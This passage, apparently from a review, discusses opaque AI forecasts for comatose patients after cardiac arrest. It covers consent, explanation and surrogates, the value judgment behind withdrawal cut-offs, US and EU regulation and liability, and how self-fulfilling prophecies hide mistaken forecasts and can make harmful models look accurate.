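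Blackman and Veerapen also suspect a double standard. Doctors diagnose some diseases as "idiopathic", meaning that the cause is unknown, and others only by ruling out the alternatives, yet nobody argues that these patients cannot consent to treatment. The comparison is only partly apt, because a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion may be unable to explain the disease but can say which other diseases she ruled out and how.

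Some of the publications in the review argue that doctors cannot treat patients effectively, or respect their dignity and autonomy, unless they can explain a diagnosis or recommendation. An explanation may keep a frightened patient from denying bad news and therefore refusing treatment that would work. It also gives the patient some dignity, because she understands how the doctor reached that conclusion. Researchers could test whether explanations reduce denial, but the claim about dignity would hold even if patients who got explanations fared no better than others.

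Blackman and Veerapen respond that patients vary widely in how much detail they want, and they cite evidence that the public trusts accurate AI systems more than understandable ones. But that evidence is about trust, and someone who trusts a system may still deserve an answer when she asks a question.

The argument from respect allows some uses of opaque systems. If an output prompts a doctor to look again at a scan and she finds something she had missed, she can explain her conclusion from the scan. One could also make an exception for patients who have very little to lose, as hospitals sometimes do for experimental drugs. That reasoning doesn't extend to forecasts for comatose patients, even though they may seem to have little to lose. An experimental drug gives a dying patient another chance, whereas a forecast of no recovery may lead doctors to stop treating someone who might have recovered.

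Blackman and Veerapen think that consent never depends on an explanation of the output. They argue that a doctor who has other evidence can give the patient her own reasons, and that a doctor who has none could not assess the explanation anyway. The second claim does not always hold. A doctor with no other evidence about a man's prognosis could still see a reason to doubt his forecast if she learned that it depended on a suppressed EEG recorded while he was heavily sedated, because sedation can itself suppress an EEG.

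### A justification for the decision

Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu (2022), in *Three observations about justifying AI*, hold that doctors owe patients a justification for at least some decisions that affect them badly. A patient denied chemotherapy would rightly be dissatisfied if told only that the hospital's algorithm had ruled her out and was rarely wrong. They say the failure to give a justification matters because it suggests that no justification exists.

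A decision can lack a justification because it ignores what the patient cares about. For example, the algorithm might account only for whether chemotherapy would lengthen her life, when she wanted the treatment to make her remaining months easier. The decision can also lack a justification because the evidence in her case is weak, even though the algorithm is reliable in general.

The doctor doesn't need to know how the algorithm works to solve either problem. She needs good reasons for the decision, and Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that a second algorithm could help her find them. This is already done with photographs of birds, where one program identifies a western grebe and another points out the long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eyes that distinguish it from similar species. A medical version would write out the medical case for a recommendation, and a trained doctor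 would judge whether it was sound. The pneumonia network, for example, rated asthma patients as low-risk, but a written case for treating them less aggressively should have sounded absurd to a doctor.

But a fluent program might have found something plausible to say about asthma. Schaefer and Savulescu raised this worry themselves three years later, in the paper with Lim that compares such a program to a hired rhetorician. The proposal is safer if the program may cite only things the doctor can check, such as a pupil reaction or a finding on a scan. Those facts can justify her decision whether or not they influenced the network.

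Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to insisting on a medical justification. Medical knowledge is incomplete, so some of a network's best recommendations will have no good medical justification, and a doctor who rejects all of these will do worse on average. They think this drawback can be worth accepting because a doctor who understands a condition can cope with surprises, while a network may become unreliable when circumstances change.

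Another option is to leave the choice to the patient. The doctor would offer one treatment that she can justify and one that the algorithm recommends for unknown reasons, and would describe the algorithm's record. But unconscious patients cannot choose, and others are badly placed to judge a new technology.

### When the patient cannot speak

A surrogate can choose on an unconscious patient's behalf, but in accepting an unexplained forecast she risks someone else's life, not her own as a patient would. A daughter who decides for her father may have to justify her choice for years to a brother who wanted to wait, and she can offer him little justification if all she knows is that the system was usually right.

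She has to work out what her father would have wanted, so she needs the forecast in terms that match his wishes. Suppose he once said that he would not want to live if he could not recognise his family. She cannot judge how likely he is to recognise them from a 4% chance of a "favourable outcome", which usually means independence. Some of the other 96% of patients might recognise their children but need help getting dressed. She therefore needs to know much more about the predicted outcome than about the network.

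If the conventional tests agree with the network, the doctor can justify her advice without it. She can tell the family that the pupils do not react, that the brain does not respond to an electrical pulse at the wrist, and that a scan shows widespread damage. Her advice is harder to justify when these tests are inconclusive and only the network predicts a poor outcome. She then has little to rely on except the network's track record, and she should tell the family so. That record may well justify telling them that the outlook is poor and that the team will repeat the tests in two days. On the view of Muralidharan and colleagues, the record probably could not justify ending treatment, because it does not show whether the evidence in this man's case is any good.

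### What doctors can tell a family

Nobody can tell the daughter why an opaque network gave her father 4%, but the doctor can answer several other questions that bear on her decision:

- *What did it predict?* The doctor should name the outcome and the date, such as living independently after six months, and say whether the forecast assumes that treatment continues.
- *In which patients did researchers test it?* The family should hear how many there were, whether they came from other hospitals, and whether many of them had failing kidneys like his.
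- *How often was it wrong?* The answer should cover forecasts of poor outcome in particular, since overall accuracy can hide them.
- *Who chose the cut-off?* If the software says "poor outcome", somebody decided how low a chance has to be to count as poor.

The question about errors has two correct answers, and they can differ a lot. One is the share of patients who would recover but are given a poor forecast, and the other is the share of poor forecasts that are wrong. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 comatose patients would recover with continued treatment. A model wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 1% of them, or two patients, and correctly predicts one for half of the other 800, or 400 patients. Of the 402 patients with a poor forecast, two would have recovered, or about 0.5%. At a hospital where 500 of 1,000 patients would recover, the same model makes five wrong predictions of a poor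 outcome and 250 correct ones, so about 2% of the patients with a poor forecast would have recovered.

A validation report would probably give the 1%, which is the same at both hospitals. The daughter wants to know about people who received the same forecast as her father, and for them the forecast is wrong about four times as often at the second hospital. At the first, the doctor could tell her that of every 400 or so patients with this forecast, about two would have recovered. The doctor should also tell her how large the study was, and that the figure holds only if the patients were treated long enough to see whether they would recover.

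The family should also know that software contributed to the forecast. If a doctor presents a network's output as her own impression, they won't know to ask about it. She doesn't have to recite everything, and some relatives will want only her advice, but she can offer the details and let them decide whether to hear them.

### Why a 1% cut-off is a value judgment

A dividing line like Elmer and colleagues' 1% chance of recovery is a choice, not a medical finding like the temperature at which a protein breaks down. Even a perfect model would not determine where to draw the line.

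In a hypothetical example, a perfectly calibrated model assesses 10,000 comatose patients. It gives 3,000 of them a 0.1% chance of recovery with continued treatment, 2,000 a 0.5% chance, 2,000 a 3% chance and 3,000 a 50% chance. The table shows what would happen if the hospital stopped treatment for everyone whose chance of recovery was below a given cut-off.

| Hospital stops treatment below | Patients whose treatment ends | Of these, patients who would have recovered | Patients who continue treatment and do not recover |
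|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,000 | 3 | 5,430 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 13 | 3,440 |
| 5% | 7,000 | 73 | 1,500 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.2% to 1% spares 1,990 patients further treatment that would not help them, but loses ten patients who would have recovered, or one for every 199 spared. Raising it again to 5% spares another 1,940 and loses 60 more who would have recovered, or one for about every 32 spared. The model is equally accurate in every row, so the hospital cannot use accuracy to choose between them. It has to decide how bad it is to keep someone on a ventilator for weeks without benefit, compared with letting someone die who would have gone home.

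The survey mentioned earlier found that healthcare providers disagree about this. Patients, whose lives are at stake, disagree too. A man who feared dependence more than death might have wanted doctors to stop at 5%, while another would have wanted them to continue at 0.2%.

The reason for a cut-off also matters. A hospital might choose 5% to spare patients suffering, or because it is short of intensive-care beds. Scarcity can be a legitimate reason, but it is unrelated to what the patient would have wanted. A surrogate who hears only "poor outcome" cannot tell that she is being asked to accept scarcity as a reason. The simplest remedy is to give the family the number and let them apply the patient's values to it. A hospital may still need a default for patients who have no family and no known wishes, but it should say who set the default and why.

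### The American test: can the doctor review the basis?

Under US law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software can depend on whether a doctor can examine the grounds for its recommendations. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets that exclusion, and it is not binding, although the statute is. The FDA first issued the new text on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. A version with a minor correction replaced it on 29 January.

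As FDA (2026) explains, software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as electrodes.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and does not replace or direct her judgment.
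- It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A network that reads EEGs does not meet the condition about signals. The FDA's examples concern the heart's electrical activity, but an EEG is also a series of voltages from electrodes on the body. The network is therefore a device, however well its outputs are explained, and the FDA has authority over its safety and effectiveness.

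The review condition matters for software that works from the patient's chart. The two-fact card for late awakening uses a single blood result and a reflex that a doctor has tested, and the FDA treats this kind of information as medical information. If software applied the card but displayed only "late awakening unlikely", the doctor could not review the basis for that prediction. For software to meet the condition, the FDA recommends that it or its labelling identify the intended patients and the inputs, describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language, and point out anything missing or unexpected in this patient's data.

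Most of this list is evidence from validation, and the FDA even accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a summary of the general approach. But the FDA also describes a hypothetical program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram and fails the condition, partly because the doctor cannot tell which variables most influenced the recommendation. An opaque model would often fail for the same reason. The law would then treat the model as a device rather than ban it, and FDA oversight would do some of the checking that the doctor cannot. This is closer to the Validation View than the wording about independent review suggests.

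Urgency counts against software as well. The FDA does not think a doctor can properly review a recommendation for a critical, time-sensitive decision, and it expects automation bias to be worse under pressure. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance removed most of the language under which urgent uses automatically failed the condition about supporting a professional's judgment. Decisions about life support are critical but usually allow days for review, and the guidance does not discuss them. In its closest examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but it does intend to enforce them for software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care. A coma forecast based on the patient's chart falls somewhere between these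 examples.

All these conditions concern what the doctor can see. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients or caregivers is a device, so the FDA would oversee an app that advised the daughter. But the guidance does not require a doctor to tell her that software contributed to the forecast.

### The European rules and their dates

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to risk. It treats AI in medical devices as high-risk when device law requires an independent body to assess the product. This category would almost certainly include a coma network, since a decision based on its output could lead to a patient's death.

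Most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists medical devices among these products. For high-risk systems on a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage, the rules apply from 2 December 2027.

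| Duty in the AI Act | What it involves | Does it cover a coma network? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency to the hospital (Article 13) | The developer must make the system clear enough for users to interpret its output, and must state its accuracy and known limits | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The people in charge must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
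| Competent staff (Article 26(2)) | The hospital must give the oversight to people with the necessary training and authority | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Notice to the person affected (Article 26(11)) | The user must tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them | No, only the separate list of uses |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | A person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | No, only the separate list of uses |
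| Notice of contact with an AI (Article 50) | People must learn that they are interacting with an AI system | Only if the patient or family deals with the system directly; since 2 August 2026 |

Oddly, the Act will give a right to an explanation to someone whose bank turns him down because of an AI credit score, but not to a woman whose father's life support depends on an AI forecast. She may still have rights under national laws on consent and patient information. The explanation the Act requires covers the decision and the system's part in it, which is closer to the justification that Muralidharan and colleagues describe than to an account of how the model works.

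The duties toward hospitals leave unclear how transparent a model has to be. A developer could argue that a good validation report lets doctors interpret an output and use it appropriately, and a critic could reply that nobody can interpret a figure of 4% with no explanation. Having the power to override an output also doesn't help a doctor know when to do so. Technical standards are supposed to make the duties more concrete, but according to the European Parliament, only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

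The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 on a way to limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise device law and the AI Act's list of product laws. Hospitals already have to support AI literacy among staff who use these systems. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that the amended duty does not require any particular level of knowledge.

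### Who is liable

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act determines who compensates a family after a mistaken forecast. In the United States, a doctor's liability depends mainly on state malpractice law. A court asks whether she gave the care a reasonably competent colleague would have given and, if not, whether her failure caused the harm. A doctor can therefore be liable for following a bad output or rejecting a good one, but not automatically.

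In a coma case, the court would probably look to the professional guidelines, which do not recommend AI forecasts. If a doctor advised withdrawal because of a network's output and the patient had none of the conventional signs of a poor outcome, her advice would be hard to defend. If she ignored the output and kept observing him, she would be following the European guideline for inconclusive cases. She would be in a more difficult position if the network predicted recovery and she advised withdrawal anyway, because the family's lawyer would ask why she had disregarded the prediction. She would need evidence about the patient to justify her advice, but she would not need to explain how the network worked.

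This could change if AI forecasts became part of normal care. Blackman and Veerapen include, among the arguments they collect, the worry that opaque systems would push doctors into "defensive medicine", following outputs dogmatically to protect themselves. A doctor who cannot say what is wrong with an output may feel safer following it.

A family with strong evidence that the doctor was careless may still lose. Under the traditional American rule, they have to show that the patient would more likely than not have recovered with proper care. If a faulty network estimated a man's chance of recovery at 1% when it was really 30%, he would probably not have recovered even with proper care. Some states soften this rule by compensating people for the lost chance of recovery.

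The family could also sue the developer. American courts have not settled how far product liability covers software, and federal law blocks many state claims about devices that have gone through the FDA's most demanding approval process. In Europe, national law still governs doctors' liability, and the European Commission withdrew a proposal for special AI liability rules in 2025. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

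Under the directive, the family would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows that they are likely. A developer therefore cannot count on a network's opacity to defeat a claim. The family would still need some evidence that their father would have recovered, and the withdrawal of life support removed the most direct way of finding out.

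## Why wrong forecasts of death can go unnoticed

If doctors stop treatment because a coma model forecasts death, a patient who would have woken dies, and researchers validating the model count the forecast as correct. Neither the researchers nor a family that sues over a mistaken forecast can easily show what would have happened if treatment had continued. On the Validation View, a doctor may rely on an opaque model because tests have shown how often it is wrong, which assumes that the tests detect its errors.

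### One hundred forecasts that come true

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 comatose patients, 200 of whom would wake if treatment continued. It forecasts no recovery for 100 patients, including ten of those 200. Doctors withdraw life support from all 100, and they all die. The other 900 stay on treatment, and 190 of them wake.

| | If everyone had stayed on treatment | What the hospital sees |
|---|---|---|
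| Forecasts of no recovery that were right | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Recovering patients with a forecast of no recovery | 10 of 200 | 0 of 190 |
| Specificity | 95% | 100% |

A larger study would make the hospital more confident without correcting its error. Using the rule of three, the hospital would estimate from 190 recoveries without an error that the true error rate is at most 1.6%, when it is really 5%. With ten times as many patients, the upper limit would fall to 0.16%, but the true rate would still be 5%. The record also doesn't depend on the model's skill. If the software had chosen the 100 patients at random, about 20 of them would have woken with continued treatment, yet every forecast would still have come true.

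In real hospitals, some families refuse withdrawal and some doctors wait, so errors can be discovered, sometimes by accident. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions after severe brain injury, mentions cases in which teams delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patient survived and recovered well. Such cases show that errors happen, but not how often. If 20 of the 100 patients stayed on treatment and two woke, the hospital could not assume that a tenth of the other 80 would have woken too, because families may have been more likely to refuse withdrawal for the patients who looked most likely to wake.

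A prediction that brings about the outcome it predicts is a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine, in which a lender charges an applicant more because a model rates him as risky, and the higher payments cause him to default. The borrower might still manage to pay, but a patient who depends on a ventilator will almost certainly die without it.

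### Why correct forecasts also block learning

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on how self-fulfilling prophecies in intensive care affect research than on the unnecessary deaths that most discussions are about. Its hypothetical patient, Hans, is a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the forecast was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

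Mertens and colleagues call a prophecy *transformative* if it changes the outcome, as it does if Hans would otherwise have recovered. They call it *operative* if the outcome would have been equally poor anyway, but came about because people acted on the prediction. The lead author, writing as Mayli M. in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, compares an operative prophecy to a blow that kills a boxer just before his heart would have failed.

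Operative prophecies can harm research even though the forecasts were correct. Suppose a second model also forecasts no recovery for 100 patients, and none of them could have woken. Doctors withdraw support from all of them, so the second model ends up with the same record as the first, which was wrong about ten. The second model was more accurate, but researchers cannot tell this from the deaths. Mertens and colleagues therefore hold that researchers cannot count any death after such a withdrawal as evidence for the test, even if every forecast was right.

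A wrong forecast of recovery is easier to notice, because treatment continues and the patient does not recover. Doctors see the patients who survive with severe disabilities after an optimistic forecast, but they never see the recoveries that other patients would have made if treatment had not been withdrawn after a pessimistic one. Mertens and colleagues suspect that this makes doctors more pessimistic over time. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and they note that an unexpected recovery can make doctors more cautious about withdrawing treatment for a while.

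Mertens and colleagues also write that researchers can never rely on feedback from self-fulfilling predictions. This is true of each death, but researchers can still estimate the error rate from other patients. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2018 study of the test in which doctors give a small electric pulse at the wrist. After adjusting for withdrawal of life support, the study estimated that the test wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 7.7% of patients who would recover. Most other studies have reported much lower rates.

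### How old mistakes enter new models

An unnoticed mistake by an established test can distort the evaluation of a new model, even if doctors never see the model's output. Suppose researchers run an EEG network on a woman who could recover, without showing her doctors its prediction. The doctors withdraw life support because the wrist test wrongly suggests that she cannot recover, and she dies. The researchers then count a prediction of a poor outcome as correct and a prediction of recovery as wrong. The network can therefore look worse than the wrist test in cases where the network was right and the test was wrong.

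When doctors do see the new result, it can influence their decisions directly. In a review that Mertens and colleagues cite, only nine of 73 studies of coma forecasts reported keeping the results from the treating doctors. The doctor may also be one of the researchers and have a hypothesis that a certain pattern predicts death. If seeing the pattern makes her more willing to stop treatment and the patient then dies, the death seems to confirm her hypothesis.

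Later, the hospital adopts the model and collects new recordings, each labelled with the patient's outcome. Developers can retrain the model on these recordings, but every patient who died because of its forecast is now labelled "poor outcome". Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) warn in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* that withdrawing life support may bias models trained on ordinary hospital data. Mertens and colleagues add that the bias may grow with each round of training.

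### A harmful model can become more accurate

Hospitals often monitor a model's accuracy after they start using it, assuming that a drop would warn them of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why this monitoring can fail.

They consider a hospital that has so far given a treatment to everyone with a condition, or to no one. It then adopts a model that uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cut-off. Two definitions matter:

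- The model is *harmful* to a group of patients if their outcomes are worse on average under the new policy than under the old one.
- The model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

This use of "self-fulfilling" differs from that of Mertens and colleagues, because it describes a model's overall performance and not a single forecast.

In their main example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, which has unpleasant side effects. It decides to keep the treatment for those with the best chance of living another six months. A model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited. Suppose there are 500 patients of each kind:

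| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.71 |

For a model based on one yes-or-no fact, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors whom the model put in the better group and the share of people who died whom it put in the worse group. Before the change, both shares were 300 of 500, so the AUC was 0.60. After the change, in which the model caused 100 more deaths within six months, the shares were 300 of 400 (75%) and 400 of 600 (67%), so the AUC rose to 0.71.

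The AUC rises because the gap between the groups has widened. Patients with the better prognosis are treated as before, while those with the worse prognosis no longer receive a treatment that helped them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model used in this way is always self-fulfilling if the treatment harms neither group, whatever the model's initial AUC. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

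Something similar could happen with less dramatic treatments. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a tool that predicts recovery after a knee replacement. Because physiotherapy is scarce, the hospital reserves intensive sessions for patients the tool predicts will recover well. The others recover slowly, partly because they get less help, so the tool looks accurate.

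A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them a drug that works, fewer of them have heart attacks. Their heart attack rate moves closer to everyone else's, so the AUC drops. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then stop using it, even though it had helped prevent heart attacks.

The proof covers a simple situation, and coma care does not fit it exactly. Doctors were withdrawing life support from some patients before any model was in use, so the model's AUC may be inflated from the start. The proof also does not establish how many models in use are harmful. Ian Simpson, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, thinks models of this kind are not widely used in the British health service and that the problem is less acute for diagnosis. A missed cancer, as in the mammography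 trial, is usually discovered anyway.

### What calibration can and cannot detect

Checking the model's calibration would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving six months. That was accurate when these patients were treated, but only 20% survived once they no longer were.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose a model is well calibrated on the old data and is still well calibrated after the hospital starts using it. For each group, its forecast then equals the share of patients with the outcome under the old policy and also the share under the new one, so the two shares must be the same. The difference between them can be written as

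new share − old share = (change in the proportion treated) × (effect of the treatment).

If the left side is zero, one of the factors on the right must be zero, so either the hospital treats the group as it did before or the treatment does not affect the outcome. Either way, the model has not changed the group's outcomes, and van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is useless for treatment decisions.

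That conclusion is too strong for life support. A model that picked out only patients who could never wake would also leave the number of recoveries unchanged, and it would be well calibrated before and after the hospital began using it. The hospital would want calibration to stay stable in that case, and the model could still spare those patients weeks of intensive care.

A hospital cannot recognise this ideal model from its calibration. If a model gives patients a 0% chance of waking and doctors withdraw life support, the forecast will look perfectly calibrated whether or not it was right. A more accurate forecast may look worse. Suppose the model in the first example had correctly given each of the 100 patients a 10% chance of waking. After withdrawal none would wake, so its forecast would seem too high. Developers who retrained it on these results would lower the forecast towards zero,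 and the next family would hear that there is almost no hope.

### What experts thought of patients who died

Nobody can observe what would have happened to patients who died after doctors withdrew life support if it had continued, so Elmer and colleagues asked experts to estimate it. Of the 2,391 patients in their Pittsburgh registry, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, because they met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The researchers classed the remaining 1,431 outcomes as uncertain. Of these patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included these 564 because doctors might have withheld some treatments from them too.

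Thirty-eight experts from several countries reviewed the cases in video meetings, usually three or four at a time. They saw a summary of each patient's history and the original brain scans and EEGs, and could ask for more details from the medical record. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The reviews took more than 1,000 hours of expert time and produced 4,381 estimates, which Schoeffer and colleagues later used to train models.

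| Chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | All experts put it this high | No expert put it this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) | 518 (36.2%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) | 988 (69.0%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) | 1,228 (85.8%) |

The median estimate of the chance of recovery was below 1%, so the 63.8% figure does not mean that nearly two-thirds of these patients would have recovered. If each of the 913 patients had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered. The 63.8% figure also depends on the size of the panel. If each expert independently had a 25% chance of seeing some hope in a given case, at least one would see it in 58% of cases with three experts and 68% with four.

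The results are harder to apply to decisions about withdrawing life support because they include patients who died of organ failure or another arrest. These patients make up 39% of the uncertain group, and many died within a day, so it is unclear how much continuing life support would have helped them.

The experts also knew that the patients had died, which could have made death seem more inevitable than it was. They had developed their judgement in the same system, where a death after withdrawal seems to confirm the forecast. Both might have made their estimates too low. On the other hand, Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have felt obliged to use the whole range of the seven-step scale they had to choose from.

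As a check, the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, and the experts rated none of them below the 25% to 50% step. When experts saw 34 cases again at least a year later, their answers were usually the same or one step away. So the experts were fairly consistent and could recognise patients who did well, but nobody can check their estimates for the patients who died.

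The study therefore provides no count of mistaken withdrawals, but it is strong evidence that recording all these deaths as correct forecasts is unsafe. In 686 cases (47.9%), experts with the same detailed information disagreed about whether the chance of recovery reached 1%. The share of patients in the registry with a good outcome would be 26% if researchers counted every uncertain case as a poor outcome, and 86% if they counted every one as good. No one could use outcomes this uncertain to show that a model makes fewer than one error in a hundred.

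Elmer and colleagues do not criticise the individual decisions, since a surrogate may reasonably stop treatment even when recovery is possible.

### Waiting longer before withdrawal

The simplest remedy is to give patients more time, and research protocols can do this. In *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest*, Lagebrant analysed TTM2, a large trial of cooling after cardiac arrest. In the trial, 881 patients went through a cautious forecasting procedure and 948 did not. Doctors withdrew life support from a little over a third of each group, at a median of 141 hours with the procedure and 53 hours without it. The groups are not directly comparable, because patients who died early never reached the procedure.

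Waiting makes the tests more reliable. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals for a year. All were still comatose three days after their cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. Thirty-three had a good outcome. Missing pupil and corneal reflexes wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in 18% of those who recovered when the researchers used each patient's first test result, but in only 3% when they used the latest result from the first two weeks. For the worst EEG patterns, the error rate fell from 10% to zero.

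In the first week, one of their patients had missing reflexes and one of the worst EEG patterns. These signs appear to satisfy the European rule for forecasting a poor outcome. By the second week both signs had gone, and the patient recovered well. If the doctors had withdrawn life support in the first week, this case would have counted as another correct forecast.

Waiting therefore prevents some errors and reveals others, but it does not expose those that remain. If doctors withdraw life support on day ten because of a mistaken forecast, the mistake is as hard to detect as it would have been on day three.

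### Hiding the forecast from the treating doctors

A forecast cannot be self-fulfilling if no one acts on it. In a validation study, researchers can withhold the model's forecasts from doctors until the patients' outcomes are known. Mertens and colleagues recommend this wherever it is compatible with good care.

Hiding test results from doctors often isn't fully compatible with caring for patients. An EEG can reveal seizures that doctors should treat, so they need to see the recording even if the researchers hide the network's forecast. When an experimental test may offer the best information available about a patient, Mertens and colleagues would let the doctors see the result and then remove that patient from the study. This protects the patient, but if doctors ask for the result mainly in difficult cases, the study will be left with mostly easier ones.

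Hiding the new forecast from doctors also doesn't stop older tests from influencing their decisions, as with the woman whose doctors relied on the wrist test. Researchers could try to remove this influence by excluding everyone who died after withdrawal. In the first example, though, that would exclude all 100 patients with a forecast of no recovery, and those are the forecasts that most need testing. Once a hospital has adopted a model, hiding its forecasts would prevent doctors from using them.

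### Evidence from places where withdrawal is rare

In South Korea and parts of Italy, doctors seldom withdraw life support, so more patients live long enough for a wrong forecast to show. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) used such patients to estimate how others would have fared if their life support had continued. They studied 497 patients from TTM2 and an earlier trial who had been taken off life support on neurological grounds more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest. For comparison, they looked for Korean and Italian patients with the same number of unfavourable signs and a similar calculated likelihood of withdrawal, based on facts such as age and how long the heart had stopped.

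The results for patients with at least two signs were reassuring. The researchers matched 133 of them with Korean patients and 69 with Italian patients, and none of these matches was living independently after six months, though 15% of the Korean matches and 25% of the Italian matches had survived with severe disabilities. Lagebrant and colleagues call the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy negligible for such patients. Before matching, the Korean and Italian groups included 413 patients with at least two signs, none of whom had a good outcome. By the rule of three, up to 0.7% of such patients could have the potential to recover well.

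Withdrawing life support from patients with fewer signs looks much more dangerous. Across all patients, 55 of the 298 Korean matches had a good outcome, compared with one of the 298 patients whose life support was withdrawn. No Korean patient with two signs had a good outcome, so all 55 must have been among the 148 matches with fewer than two recorded signs, and 37% of that group had a good outcome. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 88 of 496 patients in the trials would have had a good outcome without withdrawal.

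That estimate could be too high. A doctor in one of the trials may have stopped treatment because the patient looked worse in a way the data do not include, in which case the Korean match was healthier to begin with. Before matching, 91% of the trial patients had an arrest with a presumed cardiac cause, compared with 65% of the Korean and Italian patients. Many of the trial patients had no match.

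It could also be too low. Elmer and colleagues point out that where doctors rarely withdraw life support, they may still treat patients less intensively if they expect them to do badly. Doctors' expectations would then still contribute to bad outcomes in the comparison group, though less strongly, and this could partly explain even the reassuring result for patients with two signs.

The German study has a similar gap. Goetze and colleagues left out 39 patients whose treatment was withdrawn early, including some with the worst test results. The researchers argue that few if any of them could have recovered, because their results resembled those of patients who did badly despite continued treatment. A statistical model gave 27 of the 30 with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. But their argument assumes that patients with the same results would have had the same outcomes,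 which a study of forecasting has to test. Goetze and colleagues accept that they cannot completely exclude a self-fulfilling prophecy.

AI developers could still learn a lot from such patients, for example by testing a network from the PhysioNet challenge on recordings from Korean patients who stayed on treatment. This would reveal false predictions of poor outcome. Some errors might have other causes, such as different sedatives or less well-equipped intensive care, so good results in Korea would be easier to interpret than bad ones.

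Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend models that predict what would happen under a specified treatment. For coma, such a model would estimate a patient's chance of recovery if life support continued. To train it on ordinary records, researchers would need to know everything that influenced both the decision to withdraw life support and the patient's outcome. They would also need records of similar patients who stayed on life support. If doctors at every hospital withdrew it whenever they saw a certain EEG pattern, researchers could not estimate what would otherwise have happened to those patients without further assumptions.

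### Randomised trials of using a model

A trial can measure the harm a model does without identifying which forecasts were wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best design to be a *cluster randomised trial*, in which some doctors or hospitals, chosen at random, get access to the model and others do not. The researchers then compare how patients fare in the two groups. If a model leads doctors to withdraw life support from people who would have woken, fewer patients will recover in the group with access, even though each death looks like a correct forecast. Comparing a hospital's results before and after it adopted the model would be less reliable, because other aspects of care may also have changed.

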